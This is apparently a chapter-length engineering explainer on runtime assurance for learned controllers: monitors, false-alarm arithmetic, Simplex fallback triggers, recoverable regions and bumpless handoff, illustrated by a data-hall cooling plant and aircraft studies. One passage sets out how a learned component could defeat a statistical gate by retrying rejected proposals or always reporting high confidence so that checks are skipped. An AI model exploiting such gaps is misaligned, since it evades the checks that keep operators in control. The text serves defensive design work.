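Two independent measurements of the same thing should roughly agree. The hall's monitor could compare the wall thermometer with the loop's thermometer, or compare each five-minute forecast with the temperature that followed. An aircraft could compare its camera estimate with satellite navigation. The engineer chooses a tolerance, and any difference larger than that raises an alarm.

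Comparing sources is the most direct way to find a silent failure, because it can expose an error that otherwise looks normal. But with only two sources, the monitor can't identify which is wrong, and it detects nothing if both are wrong in the same way, as two networks trained on the same records may be. Detection can also be slow. A thermometer that drifts by 0.1°C a day stays within a tolerance of 1°C for ten days. In the Cruise crash, the wheel-speed mismatch didn't trigger a response until 5.8 seconds after the impact.

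### What happened on the runway

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the approved approach path, another the four image properties, and the third the network's internal numbers. By the paper's strict standard, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are shares of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

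| Monitor | Bad images rejected | Good images rejected | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal numbers | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would have been right 20% of the time, so two of the monitors were hardly better than chance. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. The network often worked well on images that were taken from outside the approved path or had unusual brightness.

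The researchers then degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and brightness changes. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the image-property monitor rejected 95% of them. Under the heaviest noise, that monitor rejected every image, which was reasonable because the network was wrong on 82%. The internal monitor, the best of the three on clean images, caught only about 6% of the errors under this noise. Medium "frosted" blur was the most worrying case because the network was wrong on 39% of images and the two monitors together caught less than a third of those errors.

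Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors and judged each image alone, so a more sophisticated design could well do better. Still, their 2026 test used realistic kinds of damage, and it gives an owner little reason to trust a monitor that nobody has tested on the fault in question.

Păsăreanu and colleagues got better results with TaxiNet. They extracted rules from its internal values that tended to hold when an estimate was badly wrong, then used them to check 11,108 images, rejecting 1,983. When the team sorted headings into left, right and straight, their counts imply that the heading was wrong on 58% of the rejected images and 24% of the accepted ones, but about two-thirds of the wrong headings still passed the check. An older monitor for traffic signs had a similar rate of correct alarms,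 about 55%, according to *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018).

The most encouraging result is from Sinha and colleagues, who tuned the monitor to the whole system. Their network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, and in the simulated runs the weather could worsen as the aircraft taxied. An autoencoder supplied the score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The team proceeded in three steps:

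1. They recorded 100 runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position.
2. In each run where the network failed, they noted the autoencoder's score at the first moment the estimate broke the limit.
3. They set the threshold so that only an accepted share of these scores, such as 10%, fell below it.

They then tested the monitor on 900 new runs. With an accepted miss rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the stops prevented a failure. The monitor raised almost no alarms in runs where the estimate stayed within the limit. But the 900 runs had the same mix of weather as the earlier 100, and the guarantee weakens if that mix changes.

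*Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues that withdrawing a component whenever a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs makes systems too cautious to deploy. This fits the fog result. The paper proposes monitoring safety properties directly. In the hall, an alarm would go off when the room is heading for 27°C, whether or not the readings look strange. This alarm is more relevant but usually comes later, because the temperature responds only after the controller has gone wrong.

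Many evaluations report only how well a monitor's score ranks bad cases above good ones. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a learned robot controller, warns that this is not enough and that a test for deployment must measure false alarms, misses and usable warning time. False alarms need particular attention when failures are rare.

### Why most alarms can be false

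Suppose the hall's learned controller is unreliable in 1 hour in 1,000, and the monitor flags 99% of unreliable hours but also 1% of reliable ones. Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year, the monitor flags nearly all of the 10 unreliable hours and about 100 of the 9,990 reliable ones. Only about 9% of its roughly 110 alarms are correct.

The percentage of a monitor's alarms that are correct means little without the underlying failure rate. This monitor's alarms are correct 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the runway monitors, yet it is far better. Its alarm raises the probability of a failure from 0.1% to 9%, a factor of 90, while the runway monitors' alarms raised it from 20% to 24%.

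Suppose a learned component is unreliable for 10 of 10,000 hours, and a monitor catches 99% of those bad hours with a 1% false-alarm rate. It would raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. Catching the last 1% of bad hours would add only 0.1 true alarms on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be right. This also matters because operators respond less well to a monitor that is usually wrong.

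An alarm also deserves more weight when failures are more likely. If the heatwave and the new servers make the controller unreliable in 1 hour in 10, 92% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. This assumes that the monitor still flags only 1% of good hours in a heatwave, which the fog results make doubtful.

### Waiting for several alarms

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to ignore brief alarms. He and Schumann tolerated short, infrequent breaches of their rules because they would otherwise have had too many false alarms. Suppose the hall's monitor makes three checks an hour, each as accurate as before, and triggers a handoff only if all three raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the probability of a false switch in a good hour is 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, so the expected number of false switches in 10,000 hours falls from 100 to 0.01. The monitor still catches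 97% of bad hours (99% × 99% × 99%).

Errors are seldom independent, because whatever caused one false alarm, such as a shadow on a runway, is often still there at the next check. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another at the next check, the probability of three in a row is 1% × 50% × 50%, or 0.25%. That gives 25 false switches in 10,000 hours, and about 28% of all switches are justified. If the chance of a repeat is 90%, there are 81 false switches and only about 11% of all switches are justified, which is barely better than acting on a single alarm.

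In their model of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that each image fails the check independently of the others. When an image failed, the system took another, and it aborted after ten failures in a row. With 17.9% of images failing, ten independent failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. If glare made each failure after the first 90% likely, the probability would be about 7%.

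Different kinds of monitor are less likely to make the same mistake, so an owner could require two kinds to agree before raising an alarm. The figures from Dario and colleagues imply that requiring agreement between the image-property and internal monitors would have made roughly 40% of alarms correct, but caught only about 5% of the errors.

Waiting for the third alarm also delays the response. With one check a minute, the third alarm comes two minutes after the first, and the hall can warm by 1°C in that time if it has lost all cooling. If the monitor can check only new valve settings, which arrive every five minutes, the third alarm comes ten minutes after the first, when the hall has already reached 27°C. How long the owner can safely wait depends on the physical margin left for recovery.

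### Choosing the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the owner chooses the threshold at which control passes to the fallback controller. A low threshold catches more failures but causes more false switches. An alarm justifies a handoff when the probability that it is right, multiplied by the harm from a missed failure, exceeds the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm from a false switch. For example, if 9% of alarms are right, switching is justified when a missed failure does more than about ten times as much harm as a false switch.

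The same reasoning helps choose between thresholds. Suppose a false switch costs $50 in lost energy savings and staff time. The table gives the expected cost of errors over 10,000 hours, 10 of them bad, for three possible costs of a missed failure.

| Threshold | Bad hours caught | Good hours flagged | Missed failures | False switches | Cost if a miss costs $2,000 | Cost if a miss costs $10,000 | Cost if a miss costs $1 million |
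|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 0.01 | 500 | $25,020 | $25,100 | $35,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 100 | $5,200 | $6,000 | $105,000 |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | $2,500 | $10,500 | $1,000,500 |

The high threshold is cheapest when a missed failure costs $2,000, the middle one when it costs $10,000, and the low one when it costs $1 million. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 90 false switches and prevents 0.9 missed failures, or 100 false switches for each miss prevented. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 4,400 false switches for each miss prevented.

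The owner should also compare the cheapest option with having no learned controller. If the learned controller saves $3 an hour, it saves $30,000 over the 10,000 hours. When a miss costs $1 million, that is less than the $35,000 that errors are expected to cost, so the loop should control the valves permanently.

The miss rate is the weak point in this calculation because an owner can measure it only from failures. The method that Sinha and colleagues used needs at least 20 recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of 5%, and at least 100 to guarantee 1%. If one hour in 1,000 is bad, the hall would take more than eleven years to record 100 failures. The owner would have to create most of them in simulation or planned tests, and the quality of the threshold would depend on how well the owner chose the faults.

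A less disruptive response justifies a lower threshold. A moderately high score might only narrow the range of valve openings that the learned controller may choose, while a very high one hands control of the valves to the loop. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each safety requirement to a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person to refer the problem to. For the hall, the signal might be a forecast error above 1°C on two successive settings, the action a handoff to the loop, and the person to call the operator on shift.

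## Setting the point at which the fallback must take over

On the runway images, three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors. The owner of the data hall therefore can't count on a monitor to notice every failure of the learned controller. The owner also needs to set a room temperature at which the feedback loop takes over the valves, even if the learned controller seems to be working well. If the loop can always cool the room in time from that temperature, the servers stay within their limit however the learned controller fails.

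### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A high-performing but unverified main controller runs the plant most of the time, and a verified fallback controller is ready to take over. Switching logic, also verified, uses the state of the plant to select which controller's command reaches the equipment. In the hall, the learned controller is the main controller, the feedback loop is the fallback, and the switching logic runs in the control box.

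Engineers call designs like this runtime assurance because safety depends on checks during operation rather than on a proof about the main controller. That controller can be a neural network, a conventional program too complex to verify, or a human pilot (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for machines that use large language models and similar systems, still puts a Simplex layer around the learned controller. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, a paper about their own company's product, find the same pattern in aviation guidance and space research, although many of the documents they cite are proposals, roadmaps or concept papers.

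### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The state of a plant is the list of values that determine what it will do next, such as the room's temperature and how fast it is rising. Three sets of states matter for the switch, each normally inside the one before:

- The **safe set** contains every state within the plant's limits. In the hall, this means a room at or below 27°C.
- The **recoverable region** contains the states from which the fallback can keep the plant within those limits from then on.
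- The **trigger set** contains the states in which the main controller may keep control. A handoff starts when the plant leaves this set, early enough to allow for delays.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) defines the two sets this way for a mobile-phone network. Hobbs and colleagues call the first the "constraint set" and the second the "safe set", so an owner should check which one a supplier means by "safe".

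Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between being within limits and being recoverable with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car is within its limits because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. A car with speed v that brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 8 metres per second squared, a car doing 100 mph needs about 125 metres. The car is in the recoverable region if its distance from the wall is at least v²/2a, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance at which braking must start.

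Suppose the hall's learned controller wrongly shuts the valves while both chillers are working. The room warms by 0.5°C a minute. The loop needs four minutes to stop the rise, because the valves have to open and cold water has to reach the cooling units. If the monitor waits until 27°C to hand over control, the room can reach 29°C before the loop stops the rise.

Al-Eryani points out that the recoverable region is smaller than the safe set only when the fallback can't hold the plant at the edge of the safe set, and that limited power alone doesn't make it smaller. If the loop could halt the temperature rise instantly, it could wait until 27°C even with modest cooling capacity. A fallback with too little authority may have no recoverable region at all, as happens when both of the loop's chillers are out.

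In a popular refinement, the monitor predicts where the main controller will take the plant and switches to the fallback if the prediction breaks a limit. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can also act too late. Suppose the hall's monitor predicts one minute ahead. At 26.4°C it predicts 26.9°C and leaves the learned controller in charge. A minute later it predicts 27.4°C and switches, but the room keeps warming for four minutes and peaks at 28.9°C. A longer look-ahead fails in the same way if the plant takes even longer to recover.

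The monitor has to test whether the next state is recoverable, not just whether it is within limits. Miller and colleagues prove that this keeps the plant safe. The plant starts in the recoverable region, and at each step the monitor allows the main controller's command only if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by definition it keeps the plant in the region, so the plant never leaves, whatever the main controller does.

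### Computing the recoverable region

An engineer can work out the region by hand for a room with one temperature and one rate of rise, but for an aircraft or a chemical reactor, engineers use one of three methods.

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it can never climb higher than its starting energy allows. If an engineer can find a number that always falls while the fallback is in control, a plant that starts below some value of it stays below that value. Hobbs and colleagues give an example equivalent to a damped weight on a spring, with position x and speed v. Under the fallback, the acceleration is −x − v, and both x and v must stay between −1 and 1. Their function is

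V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Differentiating V gives a rate of change of −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at rest. Every state with V of 1 or less is also within the limits, so all of these states are recoverable. They cover about 69% of the permitted combinations of position and speed. Some other states are recoverable too, but this function can't be used to prove it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such functions are hard to find for complicated plants and may leave out much of the recoverable region.

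Reachability analysis calculates every state the plant could get to, given bounds on what is uncertain. Engineers usually find the recoverable region by working backwards from the forbidden states and excluding every state from which the fallback might end up in one. Suppose the hall's temperature could rise by 0.4 to 0.6°C a minute, and the loop could take three to five minutes to stop the rise. In the worst case the hall warms by a further 3.0°C, so the region ends at 24°C. The result holds only if the real plant stays within the assumed bounds, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, predicted the reachable states of seven simulated robots, with 28 variables between them, in about two milliseconds. But those robots obeyed simple linear equations,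 and the paper describes the calculation as intractable for large nonlinear systems.

The third method is to simulate the fallback forward from the current state while the plant is running. The current state is recoverable if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as a car being parked, an aircraft circling at a safe height or a hall staying at 24°C. This is often practical when the other methods aren't, because the computer has to simulate only one path. However, it assumes that the model is accurate, and Hobbs and colleagues note that errors can grow as the simulation gets longer. A simulation that checks the temperature once a minute could also miss a brief peak between checks.

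All three methods need a model of how the plant responds to the fallback, and a fault may have changed that response. Forward simulation is easier to correct than a region computed in advance, provided the fault has been detected. After a pump fails, an engineer or a diagnostic program can change one number in the model, whereas the region has to be computed again.

### The trigger for the cooling plant

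With the valves shut, the hall warms by 0.5°C a minute, the fastest rise the learned controller can cause. The latest trigger is therefore

trigger temperature = 27 − 0.5 × (minutes from the trigger to the end of the rise)

The loop needs four minutes, which gives 25.0°C. This is cautious because the room would warm by 2°C only if it kept warming at the full rate for all four minutes. If the cooling returned steadily over that time, the room would warm by 1°C.

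The trigger must be set lower to allow for every delay. Suppose the monitor takes a minute to read the thermometer and respond, and the owner wants the operator to confirm each handoff, which takes three minutes. Suppose also that a jammed valve lengthens the loop's response from four minutes to six.

| What has to happen | Total time | Latest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Loop stops the rise | 4 minutes | 25.0°C |
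| Monitor responds, loop stops the rise | 5 minutes | 24.5°C |
| Monitor responds, operator confirms, loop stops the rise | 8 minutes | 23.0°C |
| Monitor responds, slower loop stops the rise | 7 minutes | 23.5°C |
| Monitor responds, operator confirms, slower loop stops the rise | 10 minutes | 22.0°C |

Waiting for the operator's confirmation lowers the trigger to within 1°C of the normal temperature. If the valve is also jammed, the trigger equals the normal temperature, which leaves no time for confirmation. If the owner kept the healthy plant's trigger of 24.5°C, the room would reach 28°C in the worst case with the valve jammed. Each row of the table of degraded conditions therefore needs its own trigger. When the plant can't detect which row applies, the lowest of the candidate triggers is the safe choice.

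Waiting for three high readings in a row, a minute apart, likewise lowers the trigger from 24.5°C to 23.5°C.

A second fallback also takes time. Suppose a program can shut down enough servers to stop the rise in two minutes, and the owner wants it to act only if the loop has failed. The monitor needs one minute, the loop's attempt takes four, the monitor needs another minute to detect that the room is still warming, and the shutdown takes two. The total is eight minutes, so the loop has to take over at 23.0°C. If the owner leaves the loop's trigger at 24.5°C and the loop fails, there is no time left for the shutdown.

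### The cost of switching too early

If the trigger is set too low, the fallback will take over even when the learned controller is working correctly. A large batch of computing work might warm the hall by 1°C for a few minutes, even with the valves set correctly, and a trigger at 23.0°C would switch to the fallback each time. In the earlier example, a false switch cost $50 and the learned controller saved $3 an hour. Three false switches in two days would cost $150, more than the $144 the controller would save in that time.

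The simplest remedy is to drop the confirmation. The loop takes over at 24.5°C, a message on the screen alerts the operator, and the operator can reverse the handoff if it was a mistake. A three-minute delay for confirmation is justified only if a false switch does serious harm, and handing the valves to a working loop doesn't.

Setting the trigger from the measured rate of rise is unsafe because the learned controller can change that rate. If the room were warming by 0.2°C a minute, five minutes would add 1°C, which would suggest a trigger of 26.0°C. But the learned controller might shut the valves at 25.9°C, and the room would then reach 28.4°C. To use a higher trigger safely, the control box has to check each proposed setting before passing it on. If the room is at 25.5°C and the box calculates that a proposed setting allows a rise of 0.2°C a minute, the room will be at 25.7°C after one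 minute, and the loop could still hold it to 26.5°C. The box allows the setting and checks again a minute later. If the learned controller instead proposes shutting the valves, the room would be at 26.0°C after a minute and the loop could let it reach 28.0°C, so the box rejects the setting and the loop takes over. The check depends on a good estimate of what each setting does, and a jammed valve would make that estimate wrong.

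A safety filter corrects unsafe commands without switching control completely to the fallback. When a proposed command would take the system out of the recoverable region, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that keeps the system inside. If the learned controller proposed a valve opening of 20% and the filter calculated that anything below 45% was dangerous, it would send 45%. Hobbs and colleagues note that filters act more smoothly than a switch but need more computing power. Miller and colleagues add that filters can be hard to build when the forbidden states aren't known in advance.

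#### Checking a fresh plan at every step

Verifying a fallback is hard, and a fallback simple enough to verify may be a poor one that has to take over early. Black-Box Simplex, the design that Mehmood and colleagues propose, removes the need to verify it. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback produces a complete plan that starts with this command and then brings the plant to safety.
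3. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If the plant stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, the checker stores the plan and sends its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the checker discards it and sends the next command from the last plan it stored.

If the plant starts with a plan that has passed the check, it will always have one, even if either controller is wrong at any step. In the hall, the stored plan might be to open all four valves fully and leave them open.

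Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. Their fallback used neural networks made for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone handled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the checker enforcing a 1,500-foot limit, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe, but at least 5,342 feet apart. The checker allowed 1,600 feet, so the aircraft could stay closer to their intended routes. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet.

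Half a foot of margin is acceptable only if the model is exact, as it was in these tests, where the checker and the simulated aircraft used the same one. Speed is another limit. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, while the system chose new commands every two seconds. Faster code or more processors would help, and a slow check reduces performance but not safety, because the aircraft stay on the stored plan. Checking is easier in the hall, where there is one temperature to predict and a minute between checks.

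#### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to collect rewards, to find the switching logic itself. The program earned one point for each step in which the main controller stayed in charge, and a penalty for breaking a safety limit:

penalty = −r / (γⁿ × (1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of steps in a run, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, the penalty for a violation is about 1,500 points and the rewards in a run total at most 200, so using the main controller more can never make up for a single violation.

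In simulation, the learned logic used the main controller more than the older, reachability-based logic did in most cases. When an aircraft followed another among obstacles, the main controller was in charge 89% of the time under the learned logic and 65% under the reachability-based logic. When a car followed another, the figures were 54% and 12%. The reachability-based logic used the main controller more for a vehicle with an obstacle in its path (78% against 53%) and for a group of four followers (54% against 47%). The learned logic broke no safety limit in any test, including 100 randomised runs of each scenario.

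The mathematical guarantee covers only the best possible switching logic, which training approximates. Miller and colleagues chose among the trained versions that had stayed safe in tests, which is weaker evidence than a proof. They also consider a switch overcautious if the main controller would have left the recoverable region and returned by itself. Suppose the hall's learned controller lets the room drift to 25.5°C just before a scheduled drop in server load. Leaving it in control saves energy if it then cools the room as expected, but the owner would be relying on the component that the fallback exists to replace. Switching logic trained around one version of a controller may also be wrong for the next.

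### What happened in flight

Hobbs and colleagues describe the best-documented rescue by runtime assurance, which took place over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity and over 400 knots. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on F-16s for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

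Auto GCAS simulates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares this path with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre. The F-16 version has only this recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

The automatic system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground is deliberately set to trigger late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to define a nuisance recovery as one that starts more than 1.5 seconds (about 310 metres of flight at 400 knots) before the last possible moment. They ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions. An early trigger could cause false pull-ups, and one pilot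 predicted that pilots would switch the system off after just one.

The design's requirements also forbid an automatic recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. This is sensible, but it leaves the pilot unprotected in some of the conditions where an accident is more likely. The hall has the same gap in protection when the loop's thermometer fails.

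A person is the main controller in these F-16s, so the rescue is evidence for the switching method, not for neural networks. Cofer and colleagues flew a collision-avoidance neural network with runtime assurance in a 2022 test that Miller and colleagues cite. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes neural networks trained to fly around a spacecraft and inspect it, with drones standing in for the spacecraft. Such flights show that the monitor, switch and network can work together on real machines, but not that failures are rare. Even 300 rescues without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method fails less than about once in 100 uses.

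### Replacing the learned component

A learned controller changes often. The one in the Trane trials retrained every night, too often for anyone to repeat a full safety analysis each time. Hobbs and colleagues claim that with runtime assurance, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. Collins Aerospace similarly wants the surrounding architecture to keep any unexpected behavior in a network from affecting safety, because engineers can't trace the network's code back to requirements.

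The hall's trigger of 24.5°C, for example, remains valid when the learned controller is updated. It was calculated from the temperature rise with the valves shut and the loop's response time, neither of which depends on how the controller chooses its settings.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026), a theoretical draft, proves an upper bound on the probability of breaking a safety limit. The bound is the same for any learned component, including one designed to cause harm, if three conditions hold. Every command must pass through a gate that the learned component can't bypass, the gate may admit only commands from which the fallback can still recover, and engineers must have verified the fallback separately.

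#### When a new version makes the gate weaker

Many gates test each proposed command statistically, and Wan and colleagues show that this can break the guarantee. Suppose the gate wrongly admits 5% of dangerous settings. If the learned controller proposes one dangerous setting, the chance that it reaches the valves is 5%. Suppose a new version tries again whenever the gate refuses. If all its proposals are dangerous and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

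1 − 0.95ᵏ

where k is the number of proposals. This comes to 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. If the errors always occur together, the chance stays at 5%, and in the worst case it is 5% times the number of proposals, up to certainty. The gate is unchanged, but replacing the learned component has made it up to ten times less effective over ten tries.

Cooling plants can have this problem. The Trane controller used its networks' predictions to screen up to 100,000 candidate settings at a time. A plant with no other check would have thousands of chances to admit a bad setting. Choosing the admitted setting with the lowest predicted energy use could make this worse, because a setting wrongly predicted to cool the room well with little energy would rank near the top.

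As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose working out the whole set of acceptable commands before looking at any proposal. Suppose the thermometer reads 24.4°C and is accurate to within 0.3°C. The box lists the valve settings from which the loop could recover if the room were actually at 24.7°C, and accepts only those. It refuses any other setting, no matter how many times that setting is proposed. If the box calculates the list by a fixed rule, the chance of breaking a limit is at most the chance that the room's true state ever falls outside the estimated range, plus the chance that the engineers' analysis of the plant and the fallback is wrong.

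Shortcuts that seem harmless can also break the guarantee. For example, an owner might let the box skip its check whenever the learned controller outputs a confidence of 99%. If a new version of the controller always outputs 99%, the box would never check it.

#### When the sensors can't separate safe from dangerous

No gate can make up for missing information. Suppose a setting is safe in one state of the plant and dangerous in another. Wan and colleagues prove that

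α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of admitting a dangerous setting, β is the chance of refusing the setting when it is safe, and δ measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose the hall's only working thermometer has stuck at 22°C, and a valve opening of 40% is safe if the room is at 22°C but dangerous if it is at 26°C. The sensors can't distinguish the two temperatures, so δ is 0. A gate that admits the 40% opening at most 1% of the time when the room is at 26°C must then refuse it at least 99% of the time when the room is at 22°C.

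The owner can add another thermometer, allow only settings that are safe at both temperatures, or hand control to a fallback that works at both, such as opening the valves fully. The list of acceptable settings should therefore be shorter when a sensor is lost.

#### What the owner still has to check

The new version must not be able to control anything the old one could not. The learned controller that Zhan and colleagues built sets fan speeds as well as valves. If the hall's next controller could also stop the fans, the servers might heat up faster than 0.5°C a minute, and a fallback triggered at 24.5°C would then take over too late.

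A worse learned controller also triggers the fallback more often. Wan and colleagues treat this as a loss of performance, not safety, because their proof assumes a limit on the fallback's total risk however often it is used. A real fallback can fail each time it takes over. Suppose it fails once in every 1,000 handoffs. If the old version of the controller hands over once a month, the owner can expect a failed handoff about every 83 years. If the new version hands over daily, the expected interval is less than three years. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Before giving the new version control, the owner should run it alongside the old one and compare how often each would have triggered the fallback.

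## Carrying out the switch and giving control back

When the data hall reaches 24.5°C, the control box has one minute to switch the valves from the learned controller to the feedback loop, which then has four minutes to stop the temperature rising. Four minutes is enough only if the loop starts from a sensible valve opening, has a working thermometer and is the only controller moving the valves, and a careless handoff can break any of these conditions.

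### The order of a handoff

The box works through six steps:

1. It stops accepting new settings from the learned controller and holds the valves still. If it has reason to distrust the last setting, it also prevents the valves from closing any further.
2. It checks that the loop can do the job. The loop's thermometer must agree with the wall thermometer to within 1°C, and the valves must report the position that the box last sent them.
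3. It sets the loop's stored values so that the loop's first command makes sense.
4. It changes its record of who holds the valves, and from then on forwards only the loop's commands.
5. It notifies the operator and the learned controller.
6. It confirms that the plant is responding. The valves should move within seconds, and the temperature should stop rising within four minutes.

If the loop fails its check at 24.5°C, control may pass to the operator, who probably needs more time to take over than is left. The box should therefore run the same check every minute while the loop is idle and raise an alarm as soon as the loop isn't ready to take over.

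After a switch, exactly one controller must be in charge. Suppose the network drops, the loop takes over, and three minutes later the link recovers and delivers a setting the learned controller computed before the fault. If the box accepts it, the valves jump to an outdated position. To prevent this, the box can number each period of control, give the current number to whichever controller is in charge, and discard any command with an older number.

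The opposite error leaves nobody in control. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for chilled-water valves in hotels. Only one program can send commands to the building's equipment, and it does so only for units marked as live. Tests still found a mismatch in which 78 of 104 units were shown as having the learned controller active while the interface withheld its commands. The mismatch did no harm because the controller has so far run only in shadow mode, where its settings are logged but never carried out. In a live handoff, the same mismatch could have left the valves with no controller while the operator's screen showed one.

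The learned controller must receive a signal when the handoff happens, because many learned controllers keep learning from their records. If it records that it set the valves to 20% while the loop held them at 70%, it will learn that 20% cools the room well. Ali and colleagues avoid this by recording the command the equipment executed.

### Matching the valve to avoid a jump

Suppose the network fails while a large batch of computing work has the hall at 24.5°C. The learned controller had opened the valves to 70%, which suited the load. The owner has by now retuned the loop to a gentler response of 5% per degree, and the loop's program keeps the rest of its formula in a single stored number, the integral term:

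valve opening (%) = 5 × error + integral term

The integral term stands at 27.5%, left over from a quiet night, and still grows by one point for each degree-minute of error. With an error of 2.5°C, the loop would command 12.5 + 27.5 = 40%, and the valves would close from 70% to 40% in a warm, busy hall. The integral term would then grow by 2.5 points a minute, so the loop would need about 12 minutes to return to 70%, or somewhat less as the room warmed.

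Bumpless transfer removes the jump. The box works backwards from the valve's present position to find the integral term that would produce it:

integral term = 70 − 5 × 2.5 = 57.5%

The loop then first commands a valve opening of 70% and adjusts it from there. If the room stays at 24.5°C, the opening reaches 72.5% after a minute.

The box can make this calculation once, at the handoff, or repeat it continuously while the loop is idle. Repeating it is safer because an idle loop that keeps adding up errors can build up a large integral term, a problem called integral windup. Suppose the learned controller holds the room at 22.5°C for ten hours to save energy. The loop would count half a degree of error for 600 minutes and add 300 points to its integral term. If the loop then took over, it would hold the valves fully open, and even with the room down at 21.5°C it would need more than seven hours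 to work off the excess.

A handoff is easier when the learned controller chooses targets for the loops, because the loops keep running throughout and their integral terms stay current. The learned controller in the Trane trials mostly worked this way, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it as tuning the targets of a trusted controller. A sudden change of target can still make the valves jump. If the setpoint drops from 24 to 22°C at the handoff, the hall's loop opens the valves by 10 points at once, so the box should lower the setpoint gradually.

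### When matching prolongs the fault

Bumpless transfer relies on the outgoing command being reasonable. Suppose the learned controller has wrongly shut the valves. The room passes 24.5°C, and the loop takes over a minute later, at 25.0°C. To match a valve opening of zero, the box sets the integral term to −15%. If the room keeps warming at the full 0.5°C a minute, it reaches 27°C four minutes later with the valves only 26% open. The transfer is smooth, but the loop starts from the wrong valve position and spends those four minutes correcting it.

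A rate-limited move to a safe value works better here. The box opens the valves to 70% at 35 points a minute, which takes two minutes and leaves two for the cold water to arrive. It then sets the integral term to match 70% and lets the loop continue. Without the rate limit, four valves opening at once could reduce one another's water supply until the pumps catch up.

The limit on each change has to suit the plant. Ali and colleagues allow each new valve setting to differ by at most 10 percentage points from the last one executed, whoever issued it. This makes the transfer smooth in either direction without any calculation. But a valve would need seven five-minute cycles to go from shut to 70%. Hotel guests might tolerate that delay, but the hall would overheat long before the valve reached 70%.

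The box may be unable to detect whether the last command was at fault. If the room is above 24°C, it can start from the outgoing opening or 70%, whichever is wider. This gives 70% in both examples. If that is wider than needed, it only wastes some cooling.

Other systems also have a safe direction, though it may be drastic. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) simulates an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The controller can't take back an excessive dose, so the fallback stops the insulin pump, because matching the outgoing controller's dose would continue the overdose.

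### When to give control back

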